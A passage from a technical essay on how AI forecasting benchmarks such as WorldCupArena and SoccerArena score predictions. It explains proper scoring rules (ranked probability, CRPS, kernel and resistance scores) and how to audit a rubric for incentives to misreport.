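The bracket determined the ranking, even though it offers only about a fifth of the available points, because the assistants' scores differed far more on the bracket (a standard deviation of 89 points) than on group matches (9 points). An assistant's total score had a correlation of 0.986 with its bracket points and 0.055 with its group-match points.

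GPT-5.5 Thinking gained the most from this, rising from eighth on match points to first overall. It was the only assistant to correctly pick Spain as champion, and the 20-point bonus for that pick made up most of its 27-point lead. Perplexity Pro, which had tied with Qwen for first on match points, finished ninth.

As calculated earlier, a model could gain about 19 points by always tipping a winner in 24 even matches. That would have been enough to move from near the bottom to near the top on match points. But adding 19 points to any one assistant's total would have moved it up by at most one place, and would not have changed who ranked first.

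The two bracket scores of 0 are hard to explain. Perplexity Pro earned 260 points for its group tables. Each correct qualifier is worth 3 points and everything else in the tables is worth at most 216 in total, so Perplexity Pro must have named at least 15 of the 32 teams that advanced. Under the published formula, a bracket containing those 15 teams earns at least 30 points. By the same reasoning, Grok named at least eight qualifiers, and a bracket containing them earns at least 16 points.

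The two brackets may have been missing, malformed or inconsistent with the assistants' own group tables, or the software may have given credit only for exact pairings. Shianifar and Faiud say that it counts which teams reach each round, but one alternative they suggest, scoring qualification separately from exact pairings, would be redundant if the software already did so. If the cause was formatting, part of the bracket's influence comes from how well the assistants followed instructions rather than what they knew about football.

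### Four orders for the same systems

WorldCupArena published enough scores to rank its 13 systems by result accuracy, exact scores, Scoreline and a composite of all its tasks. An equals sign marks a tie.

| System | Result | Exact score | Scoreline | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (search) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 4= | 3 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4= | 3 | 4 | 4 |
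| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4= | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 (search) | 4= | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 7 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 8= | 9 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 | 4= | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (search) | 10 | 8= | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 13 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

Partial credit rearranged the middle and bottom of the table but not the top. The two versions of Claude took the first two places on every measure. Below them, the Scoreline ranking closely matches the ranking by result accuracy (rank correlation 0.97) but only loosely matches the ranking by exact scores (0.52). GPT-5.4 with search named the fewest exact scores of any system and still came sixth on Scoreline. Although Scoreline is a measure of how well systems predict scores, it mostly ranked them by how often they picked the winner, because that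 is worth 45 of its 100 points.

A baseline taken from bookmaker odds is the clearest sign that the rule penalises a straightforward answer. Wang and colleagues used the exact score that BetVictor's odds made most likely. It was right 16.3% of the time, which would have ranked it second among the 13 systems by that measure but eleventh on Scoreline.

GLM-5.1 picked slightly fewer winners than BetVictor's odds did (68.0% against 68.3%) and fewer exact scores (13.6% against 16.3%), but its Scoreline was higher (62.3 against 53.4). Undoing the S-shaped curve applied to the published figures gives about 72.5 and 70.6. One likely reason for the bookmaker's lower Scoreline is that the most likely score in a close match is often 1–1, which earns little if either team wins. Taking the most common score among a group of football fans for each match produced the same pattern, with 15.6% exact scores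 and a Scoreline of 53.4. This evidence is only suggestive, because the baselines didn't cover exactly the same matches as the AI systems and their forecasts came from different times before kickoff.

Differences in coverage affect the AI systems too. In the published composite, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher with search than without. On the matches that both versions forecast, the version without search scores higher, which implies that the published averages come from different sets of matches. The gap between the two versions of Claude, which rank first and second, falls from 2.5 points to 0.26.

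This could also explain part of the disagreement between exact scores and Scoreline. In matches with balanced betting odds, the systems averaged 14.0% exact scores and a Scoreline of 43.1. In matches with a heavy favourite, they averaged 9.6% exact scores and a Scoreline of 70.3. A system that happened to forecast a larger share of balanced matches would therefore look better on exact scores and worse on Scoreline, as Gemini without search does.

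All the systems in OracleProto answered the same questions, so the comparison is cleaner. On its multiple-answer questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on both exact sets and partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on exact sets, with 41.4%, but twelfth on partial credit, with 69.1%. Its answers tended to be short, missing 1.27 correct options and adding 0.71 wrong ones on average, and F1 gives such answers less credit than longer ones that include more of the correct options. With only 37 questions, ranks separated by a few points could easily change in another sample.

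### Playing for first place

A leaderboard gives developers a further reason to misreport, because first place attracts more attention than a good score does. For the AI World Cup's champion bonus, four of the ten assistants picked Brazil, three France, two Argentina and one Spain. Suppose a hypothetical eleventh contestant knows these picks and gives Brazil a 20% chance of winning and Spain 15%. Picking Brazil would earn her more expected points. But if the champion pick decided the contest and ties were broken at random, Brazil would give her a 4% chance of first place, because she would tie with four others, while Spain would give her 7.5%, because she would tie with only one.

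With probability forecasts, the effect can go in the other direction, towards caution. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of 100 independent questions has a 60% chance of a yes, and she knows that her only rival will answer 0.5 to all of them. If a forecaster gives the same answer $p$ every time and a share $f$ of the questions resolve yes, the average Brier score is

$$(p-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The second term is the same for both contestants, so the contestant whose answer is closer to $f$ wins. If she answers 0.6, she wins when more than 55% of the questions resolve yes, which has a probability of 82%. If she answers 0.51, she wins when more than 50.5% resolve yes, which has a probability of 97%. Answering 0.51 gives her a worse expected Brier score but a higher chance of winning.

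In this example, the problem becomes less important as the number of questions grows and skill outweighs luck. With 1,000 questions, the honest forecaster wins about 99.9% of the time, but reporting 0.51 still gives her a slightly better chance. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe et al., 2025) proves that however many questions there are, the best forecaster can have a reason to report more moderate probabilities than she believes.

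But they also proved that in a contest between two people, both will report approximately what they believe if each is uncertain enough about the outcomes and about how good the other is. In the example above, the forecaster has to know her rival's answers to place her own right next to them.

Sempere and Lawsen described similar problems on platforms for human forecasters in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). They argued that when a tournament pays only the top few places, contestants have reason to distort their probabilities and withhold useful information. A weaker forecaster may do best by gambling, as the contest winner quoted near the start did, and a stronger one by staying close to the field.

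The football results show no sign of AI systems taking such gambles. All 13 systems in WorldCupArena named France, Spain, Brazil and Argentina as the four semi-finalists, so all missed England. Four picked Spain as champion. A contestant who wanted to finish ahead of 12 similar rivals would have had good reason to choose at least one different team.

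## How can near misses be rewarded without inviting misreports?

A benchmark that asks for probabilities can give more credit for a near miss than for a wild one and still make it best for forecasters to report what they believe. Several statistical formulas do this. The oldest suits outcomes with a natural order, such as weeks. Another takes the organiser's preferred table of credits and corrects it so that it rewards honest reports. An organiser can also keep an existing points system and have software choose the answer from the forecaster's probabilities.

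### A Brier score at every threshold

Suppose a flu season will peak in week 1, 2 or 3. A forecaster's probabilities for the three weeks also answer two yes/no questions: will it peak by the end of week 1, and will it peak by the end of week 2? The ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969, adds up the Brier scores of those answers:

$$\text{RPS}(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r-1} (P_k - O_k)^2.$$

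Here $r$ is the number of categories, $P_k$ is the total probability on the first $k$ of them, and $O_k$ is 1 if the outcome is among the first $k$ and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Many papers divide the sum by $r-1$, which changes the scale but not the incentives. The figures below use the undivided sum.

The score penalizes a distant miss more because the forecaster is wrong about more thresholds. If the peak comes in week 1, a forecaster who was certain of week 2 is wrong about one threshold and gets a penalty of 1, while one who was certain of week 3 is wrong about both and gets a penalty of 2.

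It also rewards honesty. Each term is a Brier score, so the forecaster gets the best expected score on it when $P_k$ is her actual probability for that threshold. An honest report therefore optimizes every term at once. Any other report changes at least one $P_k$ and has a worse expected score.

If the three weeks are equally likely, the penalties are as follows.

| Report | Peak in week 1 | Peak in week 2 | Peak in week 3 | Expected penalty |
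|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Certain of week 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |

Falsely claiming certainty was the best report for this belief under the multibin score that FluSight used, but here it raises the expected penalty by half. Any misreport adds $\sum_k (P_k - Q_k)^2$ to the expected penalty, where $Q_k$ is the forecaster's actual probability for threshold $k$. In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster did best under the multibin score by ruling out the week she thought most likely. Here, that report would raise her expected penalty from 0.72 to 0.83.

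The formula has to square the differences for the honest report to do best. If it added up absolute differences instead, the honest report in the table would have an expected penalty of 0.889 and the certain one 0.667, so a forecaster would do better to report certainty. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) works out the best report for other powers too. A forecaster who believes there is an 80% chance of a peak by some week does best to say 94% if the power is 1.5, and 67% if it is 3.

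*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example in which wind power output could fall in any of five bands and fell in the middle one. Two forecasters both gave that band 60%. The first split the remaining 40% evenly between the two neighbouring bands, and the second split it evenly between the two outermost bands. The Brier score gives both forecasters a penalty of 0.24, whereas the ranked probability score gives the first a penalty of 0.08 and the second 0.16.

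With only two outcomes, there is one threshold and there are no near misses, so the ranked probability score is the same as the Brier score. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) points this out for League of Legends, which has no draws.

### From weeks to numbers and ranges

For a quantity such as a price or a duration, one can put a threshold at every possible value and replace the sum with an integral. The result is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

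$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx = E|X - y| - \tfrac12 E|X - X'|.$$

$F(x)$ is the reported probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and the indicator is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the reported distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which offsets part of the penalty a forecaster would otherwise receive for reporting her uncertainty.

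A report of a single value has no spread, so its CRPS is the ordinary absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery see this as an advantage, because the score then compares single-number and probability forecasts directly, in the units of the quantity itself. The strike forecaster, who expects the strike to last 10 more days on average but thinks short durations are likelier than long ones, has these expected penalties:

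| Report | Expected CRPS (days) |
|---|---|
| Her full distribution | 5.0 |
| Certain of 6.9 days (her median) | 6.9 |
| Certain of 10 days (her mean) | 7.4 |
| Certain of 2 days | 8.4 |

Reporting "2 days" was her best choice when the rubric gave full marks to any answer within two days of the outcome, but it is the worst of the four under CRPS.

The forecaster who was sure the Fear and Greed Index would be either 40 or 46 can also report that belief. Her honest report has an expected penalty of 1.5 points, while claiming to be certain of 40, 43 or 46 has an expected penalty of 3.

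A model may find it hard to write out a whole distribution, and the weighted interval score needs only a median and a few ranges:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac12}\left(\tfrac12 |y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, I_k\right).$$

Here $m$ is the reported median, $K$ is the number of ranges, and $\alpha_k$ is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside range $k$, such as 0.1 for a 90% range. $I_k$ is the interval penalty from the section on single numbers, with $2/\alpha_k$ in place of 20. Suppose the strike forecaster reports a median of 7 days and a 90% range of half a day to 30 days. Her penalty is 2.65 if the strike ends after 12 days, and 18.65 if it lasts 40 days, ten days beyond the range.

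On average, a forecaster minimises the first term by reporting her honest median and each interval penalty by reporting the honest ends of that range, so the sum is proper. With many evenly spaced ranges, the sum comes close to the CRPS. With only a few, it doesn't depend on how she spreads her probability between the requested values, so it is proper but not strictly proper for her whole belief.

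### Correcting a table of credits

An organiser may already have a table of credits, where $K(x, y)$ is the credit that answer $x$ earns when the outcome is $y$. Suppose an exact week earns 1, an adjacent week 0.5 and any other week nothing. The obvious way to apply this table to a probability forecast $p$, averaging the credits as $\sum_x p(x)K(x,y)$, rewards false certainty. If three consecutive weeks are equally likely, an honest report earns 0.556 on average, while reporting certainty about the middle week earns 0.667.

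A kernel score doubles the average credit and subtracts a term that depends only on the report:

$$S(p, y) = 2\sum_x p(x)K(x,y) - \sum_x\sum_{x'} p(x)p(x')K(x,x').$$

Higher scores are better. The subtracted term is the average credit that an answer drawn at random from the report would earn if a second, independent draw were the correct answer. This term is large when the report puts its probability on a few similar answers, so it offsets the advantage of concentrating there.

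| Report | Average credit | Kernel score |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Certain of week 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The reason is a rearrangement much like the one for the Brier score. If the forecaster believes $q$ and reports $p$, her expected kernel score is

$$\sum_{x,x'} q(x)q(x')K(x,x') - \sum_{x,x'} d(x)d(x')K(x,x'), \qquad d = p - q.$$

She can't affect the first sum. The second is the amount she loses by misreporting, and it is zero when $p = q$. If the table gives 1 for an exact answer and 0 for any other, the whole score is 1 minus the Brier score.

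The same correction works for AI judges, provided they submit probabilities. In the essay example, the judge gave a 45% probability to a 5, 20% to a 4 and 35% to a 3, and half credit for adjacent ratings made 4 the best answer. Under the kernel score, reporting those probabilities honestly earns 0.525 on average, while putting 100% on 4 earns 0.20. If judges must name a single rating, the kernel score is twice the partial credit minus 1, so 4 is again the best answer.

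### Which tables work

Every misreport has to worsen the forecaster's expected score, and some tables don't ensure this. Positive definite tables do, meaning those for which $\sum d(x)d(x')K(x,x')$ is positive for any set of numbers $d$ that aren't all zero. The exact requirement is slightly weaker. Since $p$ and $q$ each add up to 1, their differences add up to zero, so the sum only has to be positive for numbers $d$ that add up to zero and aren't all zero. Hilfiker and colleagues state that, for a finite list of outcomes, the kernel score is strictly proper if and only if the table meets this weaker requirement.

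Adjacent credit of 0.5 passes for any number of weeks, but 0.8 fails with three or more. Taking $d = (1, -2, 1)$ gives $6 - 8 \times 0.8$, or −0.4, so misreporting by shifting probability between the middle week and the outer ones can raise the expected score. If three weeks are equally likely, reporting certainty about the middle one earns an average kernel score of 0.733, compared with 0.689 for an honest report.

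The failing table is, in a sense, inconsistent. If week 1 is nearly as good as week 2, and week 2 is nearly as good as week 3, then week 1 should earn some credit when the answer is week 3. With three weeks, raising the credit for a two-week miss above 0.2 fixes the problem. A simple choice is to reduce credit by the same amount for each week of error, as in 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The kernel score is then the ranked probability score on a different scale.

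If a two-week miss earns nothing, the credit for a one-week miss must stay below 0.75 on a three-week scale, and this limit falls towards 0.5 as the scale gets longer. By the same argument, a one-week miss can't earn full marks unless every answer does. An organiser who considers a one-week miss completely harmless can't express that in a kernel score, but could merge the weeks into wider bins.

### Nearness on a network

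Some outcomes don't lie along a line. An epidemic may have started in any town on a road network, and an image classifier that mistakes a golden retriever for a Labrador makes a smaller error than one that mistakes it for an elephant. Adapting the CRPS by using the shortest route between two towns as the distance can go wrong, as the following example shows.

Three villages are each connected by road to the same two market towns, and there are no other roads. A forecaster is sure that an outbreak began in one of the villages and considers them equally likely. Any two villages are two roads apart, so her honest report has an expected penalty of 0.667. She can lower it to 0.5 by assigning 50% to each market town, even though she has ruled both out, because each town is one road from every village.

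Hilfiker and colleagues solve this with a distance from electrical engineering. They treat every link as a resistor of one unit and measure the resistance between each pair of places. Two places are closer if many routes connect them. Writing $\omega_{ij}$ for the resistance between places $i$ and $j$, their Resistance score is

$$S_{\text{res}}(p, i) = \sum_j p_j\,\omega_{ij} - \tfrac12\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k\,\omega_{jk}.$$

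The resistance-based penalty is strictly proper on any connected network. In the example, the resistance is 1 between two villages and 2/3 between any other pair of places. The honest report now has an expected penalty of 0.333, while naming the market towns still has an expected penalty of 0.5.

The score includes two older ones as special cases. It equals the ranked probability score when the places form a line, and a constant multiple of the Brier score when every place links directly to every other. On a tree, such as a classification of animals, the resistance between two labels is the number of links on the path between them.

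In image classification, developers can also improve their score on a common distance-based measure without improving the model. The measure averages the distance in the tree between the true label and the model's top few guesses. As Hilfiker and colleagues recount, Karthik and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a developer can reduce this average without retraining by ranking the labels by expected distance instead of probability. This changes the model's list of answers but not the probabilities it assigns to the labels.

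Resistance may be less useful on large, densely connected networks, where it depends mostly on how many links each place has. Hilfiker and colleagues show that this part cancels out of their score, but it is an open question whether what remains still reflects the network's overall shape. They also offer a Diffusion score with an adjustable scale. At the smallest scale it is the Brier score, and as the scale grows it comes closer to measuring only whether the forecaster picked the right cluster of places.

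### Letting the organiser choose the tip

A kernel score is an awkward replacement for football points, because an organiser may want to reward the exact score, the margin and the winner in particular proportions and to report the familiar points. The forecaster can instead submit a probability for every scoreline. Software then finds the tip with the most expected points under those probabilities, enters it for her and scores it under the original points system.

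In the match where the teams are expected to score 1.4 and 1.2 goals, the forecaster reports that 1–1 is the most likely score. Under SoccerArena's rubric, the software still enters 1–0, which earns an expected 0.95 points. Readers can see that she thinks 1–1 is more likely, and she loses no points by reporting it.

Let $a(p)$ be the tip that the software enters for the report $p$, and let $L(a, y)$ be the points that tip $a$ earns when the outcome is $y$. The forecaster's score is then $L(a(p), y)$. If she reports her belief, the software enters the tip with the most expected points under that belief, so no other report can give her a higher expected score.

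Brehmer and Gneiting call this properization and trace the general idea to earlier work by Grünwald and Dawid. It applies to most of the rubrics in the earlier sections. For the F1 question with four options and one correct answer, the software would tick the two most likely options. Under FutureX's curve, it would enter 43 for the index that was sure to be 40 or 46. But if several options can be correct, the forecaster has to report probabilities for sets of options, because the best set to tick can depend on which options occur together.

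A system that knows the rubric also loses its advantage over one that doesn't. Both get the best tip for the probabilities they submit, so any difference in expected points comes from the probabilities.

The guarantee is weaker than for the other scores because many reports lead to the same tip. A forecaster who claimed to be certain of 1–0 would earn an average of 0.95 points, the same as the honest forecaster. The method's score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. The method gives ordinary accuracy when applied to the rain client's absolute error.

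Subtracting a small multiple of the Brier score fixes this:

$$L(a(p), y) - w\,B(p, y), \qquad w > 0.$$

Any positive weight $w$ makes the total strictly proper, because the honest report is one of those that maximize expected points and the only one that minimizes the expected Brier score. In the same match, the honest table of scorelines has an expected Brier score of 0.93, while falsely claiming certainty about 1–0 has 1.79. With a weight of 0.1, the false claim loses about 0.09 points on average. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a similar addition in the harder case where a forecast affects the decision that follows it, and the strictly proper part needs suitable scaling.

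In WorldCupArena, a Brier score couldn't make the tip honest because the forecaster chose the tip separately. Here she chooses only the probabilities.

The method fails if no best answer exists. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a forecaster who states a mean and a variance and gets a penalty equal to her squared error divided by that variance. She can always lower her expected penalty by stating a larger variance, so the software has no best answer to give. If the organiser caps the variance, the best variance to state is always the cap, and the repaired score is ordinary squared error divided by the cap.

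### Why they all work

A single theorem covers every score in this section. For a yes/no question, let $G(q)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes $q$, with higher scores better. A scoring rule is proper if $G$ is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and the rule takes the form

$$S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1-p)\,G'(p), \qquad S(p, 0) = G(p) - p\,G'(p).$$

If the forecaster believes $q$ and reports $p$, her expected score is $G(p) + (q-p)G'(p)$, where $G'(p)$ is the slope of the curve at $p$. This is the height at $q$ of the tangent to the curve at $p$. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no report has a higher expected score than $G(q)$, which she gets by reporting $q$. If the curve has no straight segments, every other report has a strictly lower expected score.

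For the Brier score with its sign reversed, the curve is $G(q) = -q(1-q)$. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of −0.21. The tangent to the curve at 0.9 equals −0.25 at 0.7, which matches the value for a report of 0.9 in the table at the start.

Savage described this form in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version that covers any kind of outcome. They also prove the converse, that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function in this way, apart from some rules with infinite scores. An organiser who wants to reward near misses without inviting misreports is therefore, in effect, choosing a convex function.

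For a kernel score, $G$ is the sum $\sum q(x)q(x')K(x,x')$, which is convex exactly when the credit table meets the condition. When software chooses the tip, each tip's expected points are linear in the belief, and $G$ is the highest of these values. $G$ is then convex but made of flat pieces, which is why reports that lead to the same tip earn the same points. Adding a Brier score makes the flat pieces curved.

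A scoring rule can have a convex expected-score curve and still reward misreporting. Under absolute error, an honest forecaster with belief $q$ expects a score of $-2q(1-q)$, which is convex and has the same shape as the Brier curve. But the rule doesn't take the required form, so the lines for its reports cut through the curve instead of just touching it. At a belief of 0.7, the expected score is −0.42 for an honest report and −0.30 for a report of 1.

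### Weighting by the outcome undoes the guarantee

An organiser can add proper scores together, or give some questions more weight before anyone knows the answers, without rewarding misreports. Weights that depend on the answer can reward them. Brehmer and Gneiting note that if a proper score is multiplied by such a weight, a forecaster expects to score best by multiplying their probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

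Suppose a benchmark about financial crises counts a question double if the crisis occurs. A forecaster who believes a crisis has a 20% chance of occurring does best to report $0.4/(0.4 + 0.8)$, or 33%. If the benchmark instead counts every question about crises double, whether or not the crisis occurs, her best report is 20%.

A common training method introduces such weights without anyone choosing them. The reinforcement learning described in the previous section subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In *ALPHABET* (October 2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues show that subtracting the average preserves the incentive of a proper score, but dividing by the standard deviation can change the probabilities the model learns to report.

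Suppose a model's answers lie close to 0.7 on questions that resolve yes 70% of the time. A small change in the answer affects the Brier score less than half as much after a yes as after a no, so the group's scores are less than half as spread out after a yes. Dividing by the spread therefore gives the yes outcomes more weight. Training then pushes the model towards about 0.84 instead of 0.7, according to the formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups. Once its answers are near 0.84, the target moves to about 0.93, and so on towards 1. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

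Ye and colleagues tested this on an open model, GLM-4.5-Air. Dividing by the standard deviation made the model's probability scores worse but hardly changed how often its top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Should distance count in football?

Researchers disagree about whether strictly proper scores for football forecasts should treat a draw as a near miss. Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, because an away team trailing by one goal needs one goal to draw and two to win. They test several scoring rules on five imaginary matches, each with two competing forecasts, and find that only the ranked probability score gives the better score to the forecast they consider better every time.

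The table shows two of those matches, with the probabilities reprinted in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019). Both matches end in a home win, and Constantinou and Fenton prefer forecast A in each. Lower scores are better.

| Match and forecast | Home, draw, away | Ranked probability score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match 4, A | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.245 | 0.51 |
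| Match 4, B | 0.60, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.51 |
| Match 5, A | 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.304 | 0.56 |
| Match 5, B | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.51 |

In match 5, forecast B gave the actual result a higher probability than forecast A did. Constantinou and Fenton defend their choice of A with the example of a gambler who bets that the away team won't win, because A is the better guide for that bet.

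Wheatcroft replies that a single result can't show which forecast was better. If a match really has a 90% chance of a home win, a forecast of 90% is better than a forecast of 100%, even when the home team wins. He also points out that if a home win were certain in match 5, the ranked probability score would still rate A higher, rewarding probability on a draw that couldn't happen. For the gambler, Wheatcroft would score the probability that the away team doesn't win as a separate yes/no forecast.

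Some algebra makes the disagreement simpler than it looks. With three outcomes, the two thresholds are whether the home team wins and whether the away team wins. The ranked probability score is therefore

$$(p_H - o_H)^2 + (p_A - o_A)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast for a home or away win and $o$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the same sum plus $(p_D - o_D)^2$ for the draw. In football, "sensitivity to distance" amounts to leaving out the error on the draw. The score is still strictly proper, because the other two probabilities determine the draw's.

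Wheatcroft also ran simulations in which one of two forecasters always knew the true probabilities, and counted how often each score picked out that forecaster. In the larger simulation, which used betting odds from 39,343 real matches, the logarithmic score generally did best. When the two forecasters were very similar, the Brier score also beat the ranked probability score. When they differed more, there was generally no significant difference between the Brier and ranked probability scores.

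In the simulation based on match 4, the ranked probability score was clearly worse than the other scores at finding the better forecaster. Both forecasts give a home win a 60% chance, so a home win is no evidence for either. But under the formula above, the ranked probability score gives A the better score after every home win, because A gave an away win a lower probability. This adds noise to the comparison. By a rough calculation, the ranked probability score needs about 60% more matches than the Brier score to be equally likely to find the better forecaster.

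The logarithmic score's success is less informative because the design almost guarantees it. Comparing two forecasters' total logarithmic scores means comparing the probabilities they gave to the actual results. If one of them is exactly right, no other comparison identifies that forecaster more reliably, ties aside. Real forecasters are all wrong to some extent, a case Wheatcroft mostly leaves to future work. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can then rank forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an organiser has to decide which errors matter.

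Football researchers haven't settled the question, which *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) calls a topic of debate. In 2026, *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* used the ranked probability score as its main measure for Italian league matches because the outcomes are ordered. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, also from 2026, reported the logarithmic score alongside the ranked probability score because of Wheatcroft's argument.

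The case for rewarding near misses seems weak for a match with three outcomes, unless errors about draws matter less than other errors. It is stronger for a flu peak that could come in any of 30 weeks. The logarithmic score is the same for a forecaster who put most of her probability one week from the peak and one who put it ten weeks away, as long as both gave the actual week the same probability. The first forecast would be much more useful to a hospital planning its staffing.

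## How can a benchmark's rubric be tested and replaced?

Changing a scoring rule takes work and makes new results hard to compare with old ones, so an organiser will first want to know whether the current rubric does any harm. Anyone with the rubric, the prompt and a file of past forecasts can check this. Schröder and colleagues have published all three for SoccerArena, so it is a convenient example.

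### What the rubric rewards

An auditor first makes a table with a row for every possible report, a column for every possible outcome, and the credit in each cell. For football scores of up to five goals a side, the table has 36 rows and 36 columns, and a few lines of code can fill it in. A cell that the auditor can't fill in, like SoccerArena's credit for a draw with the wrong score, is cause for concern.

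The auditor can also look for a row that is never worse than another row. Under the within-one-point measure for judges, the row for a 4 is never worse than the row for a 5, so the auditor can spot the problem without calculating expected scores.

Most problems show up only when the auditor tests the rubric against particular beliefs. These should be beliefs that forecasters plausibly hold, such as those implied by bookmakers' odds or stated by AI systems in earlier rounds. For each belief, the auditor notes both the report that maximizes expected credit and the answer that the prompt asks for, along with the difference in their expected credit.

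That difference matters if it is large compared with the gaps between systems. The best two models in SoccerArena averaged 1.39 and 1.36 points per match, and the worst averaged 1.17. A model that predicts the most likely score gives up about 0.05 points in the earlier match with 1.4 and 1.2 expected goals, and about 0.33 points in the match with 1.9 and 1.1. If a third of a tournament's matches resembled the second one, an honest model would give up about 0.11 points per match, half the gap between first and last place.

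SoccerArena's prompt asks for the most likely score, so its rubric fails this check. If a prompt asks only for a "prediction", the auditor can't tell which answers are honest, so the wording needs fixing before the formula. A prompt that explains how points are awarded and asks for the best-scoring answer passes.

### Simple strategies on old questions

The auditor can then score strategies that take no skill, such as always giving the middle rating or ticking every option. If one of them beats a real system, the score is a poor measure of forecasting ability. FutureWorld's rubric fails this test because ticking every option would have beaten Grok 4.20 on multiple-choice questions.

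Always backing the favourite is a different kind of test, because bookmakers' odds contain a lot of information. In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang and colleagues found that six models predicted 63.9% of match outcomes correctly on average, the same as backing the bookmaker's favourite every time. The models usually picked the favourite too, and taking a majority vote among them brought no improvement. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the models had information beyond what was in the odds, although this doesn't make outcome accuracy a faulty score.

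A simple strategy can also expose a flaw in the measure. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI agents place virtual bets of up to $100 on each match. Betting a flat $100 on every favourite would have made $1,041, while the most profitable agent, Grok, made $650. But the flat strategy staked $10,400 and Grok staked $6,305, so each made about 10 cents per dollar staked. Ranking by total profit would therefore partly reward betting more.

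The auditor can also make the same change to every archived answer and rescore them. For example, the auditor might replace each predicted draw with a 1–0 win for the team more likely to win, or add one more option to every list. If nearly every system's score rises, developers who tune their systems on the score will probably make the same change. If no score rises, the rubric may still be vulnerable to changes the auditor didn't try.

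### Ranking the systems again

If the archive contains probabilities, the auditor can rank the systems by a strictly proper score and compare that ranking with the rubric's. The table shows both rankings for SoccerArena's forecasts made about 24 hours before kickoff with the prompt that asks for probabilities first.

| Model | Brier score | Rank | Points per match | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.506 | 1 | 1.36 | 2 |
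| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 2 | 1.39 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.520 | 3 | 1.27 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.524 | 4 | 1.19 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.527 | 5 | 1.24 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.528 | 6 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 0.546 | 7 | 1.17 | 7 |

The two measures rank different models first, and Grok and Claude swap fourth and sixth place. I wouldn't attribute these differences to the rubric. Schröder and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of models on the Brier score and found no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. Even the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, swaps DeepSeek and Grok. I would be more concerned if a system fell several places under every proper score, and still did so when the auditor repeated the comparison on random subsets of the matches.

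Some archives lack the data for this check. Shianifar and Faiud have released their raw responses and scoring code, but they asked each assistant for one confidence value per match, not a probability for each outcome. An auditor could treat that value as the probability that the assistant's stated outcome was right, but the rubric gave no points for it, and the assistants' average confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (−0.06).

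Calibration error can't replace a proper score. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is much more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks her higher, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster. Of the four agents that Ding and colleagues tested, Gemini had the best calibration but the worst Brier score.

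### When the benchmark has to keep single answers

Some users need a single number or a single final score. An organiser who serves them should decide which summary of the forecast to ask for before choosing the scoring formula. If the organiser asks for the most likely final score, the benchmark can give credit only for exact predictions. If the organiser asks for the mean of a quantity, squared error works as long as it has no floor.

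Near misses can still earn credit when the outcomes are ordered categories. Taggart and Loveday describe a scoring table for dry conditions, light rain and heavy rain in which the penalty grows by the same amount for each category the forecast is off by. The best report is then the category that contains the forecaster's median, so prompting for that category matches the score.

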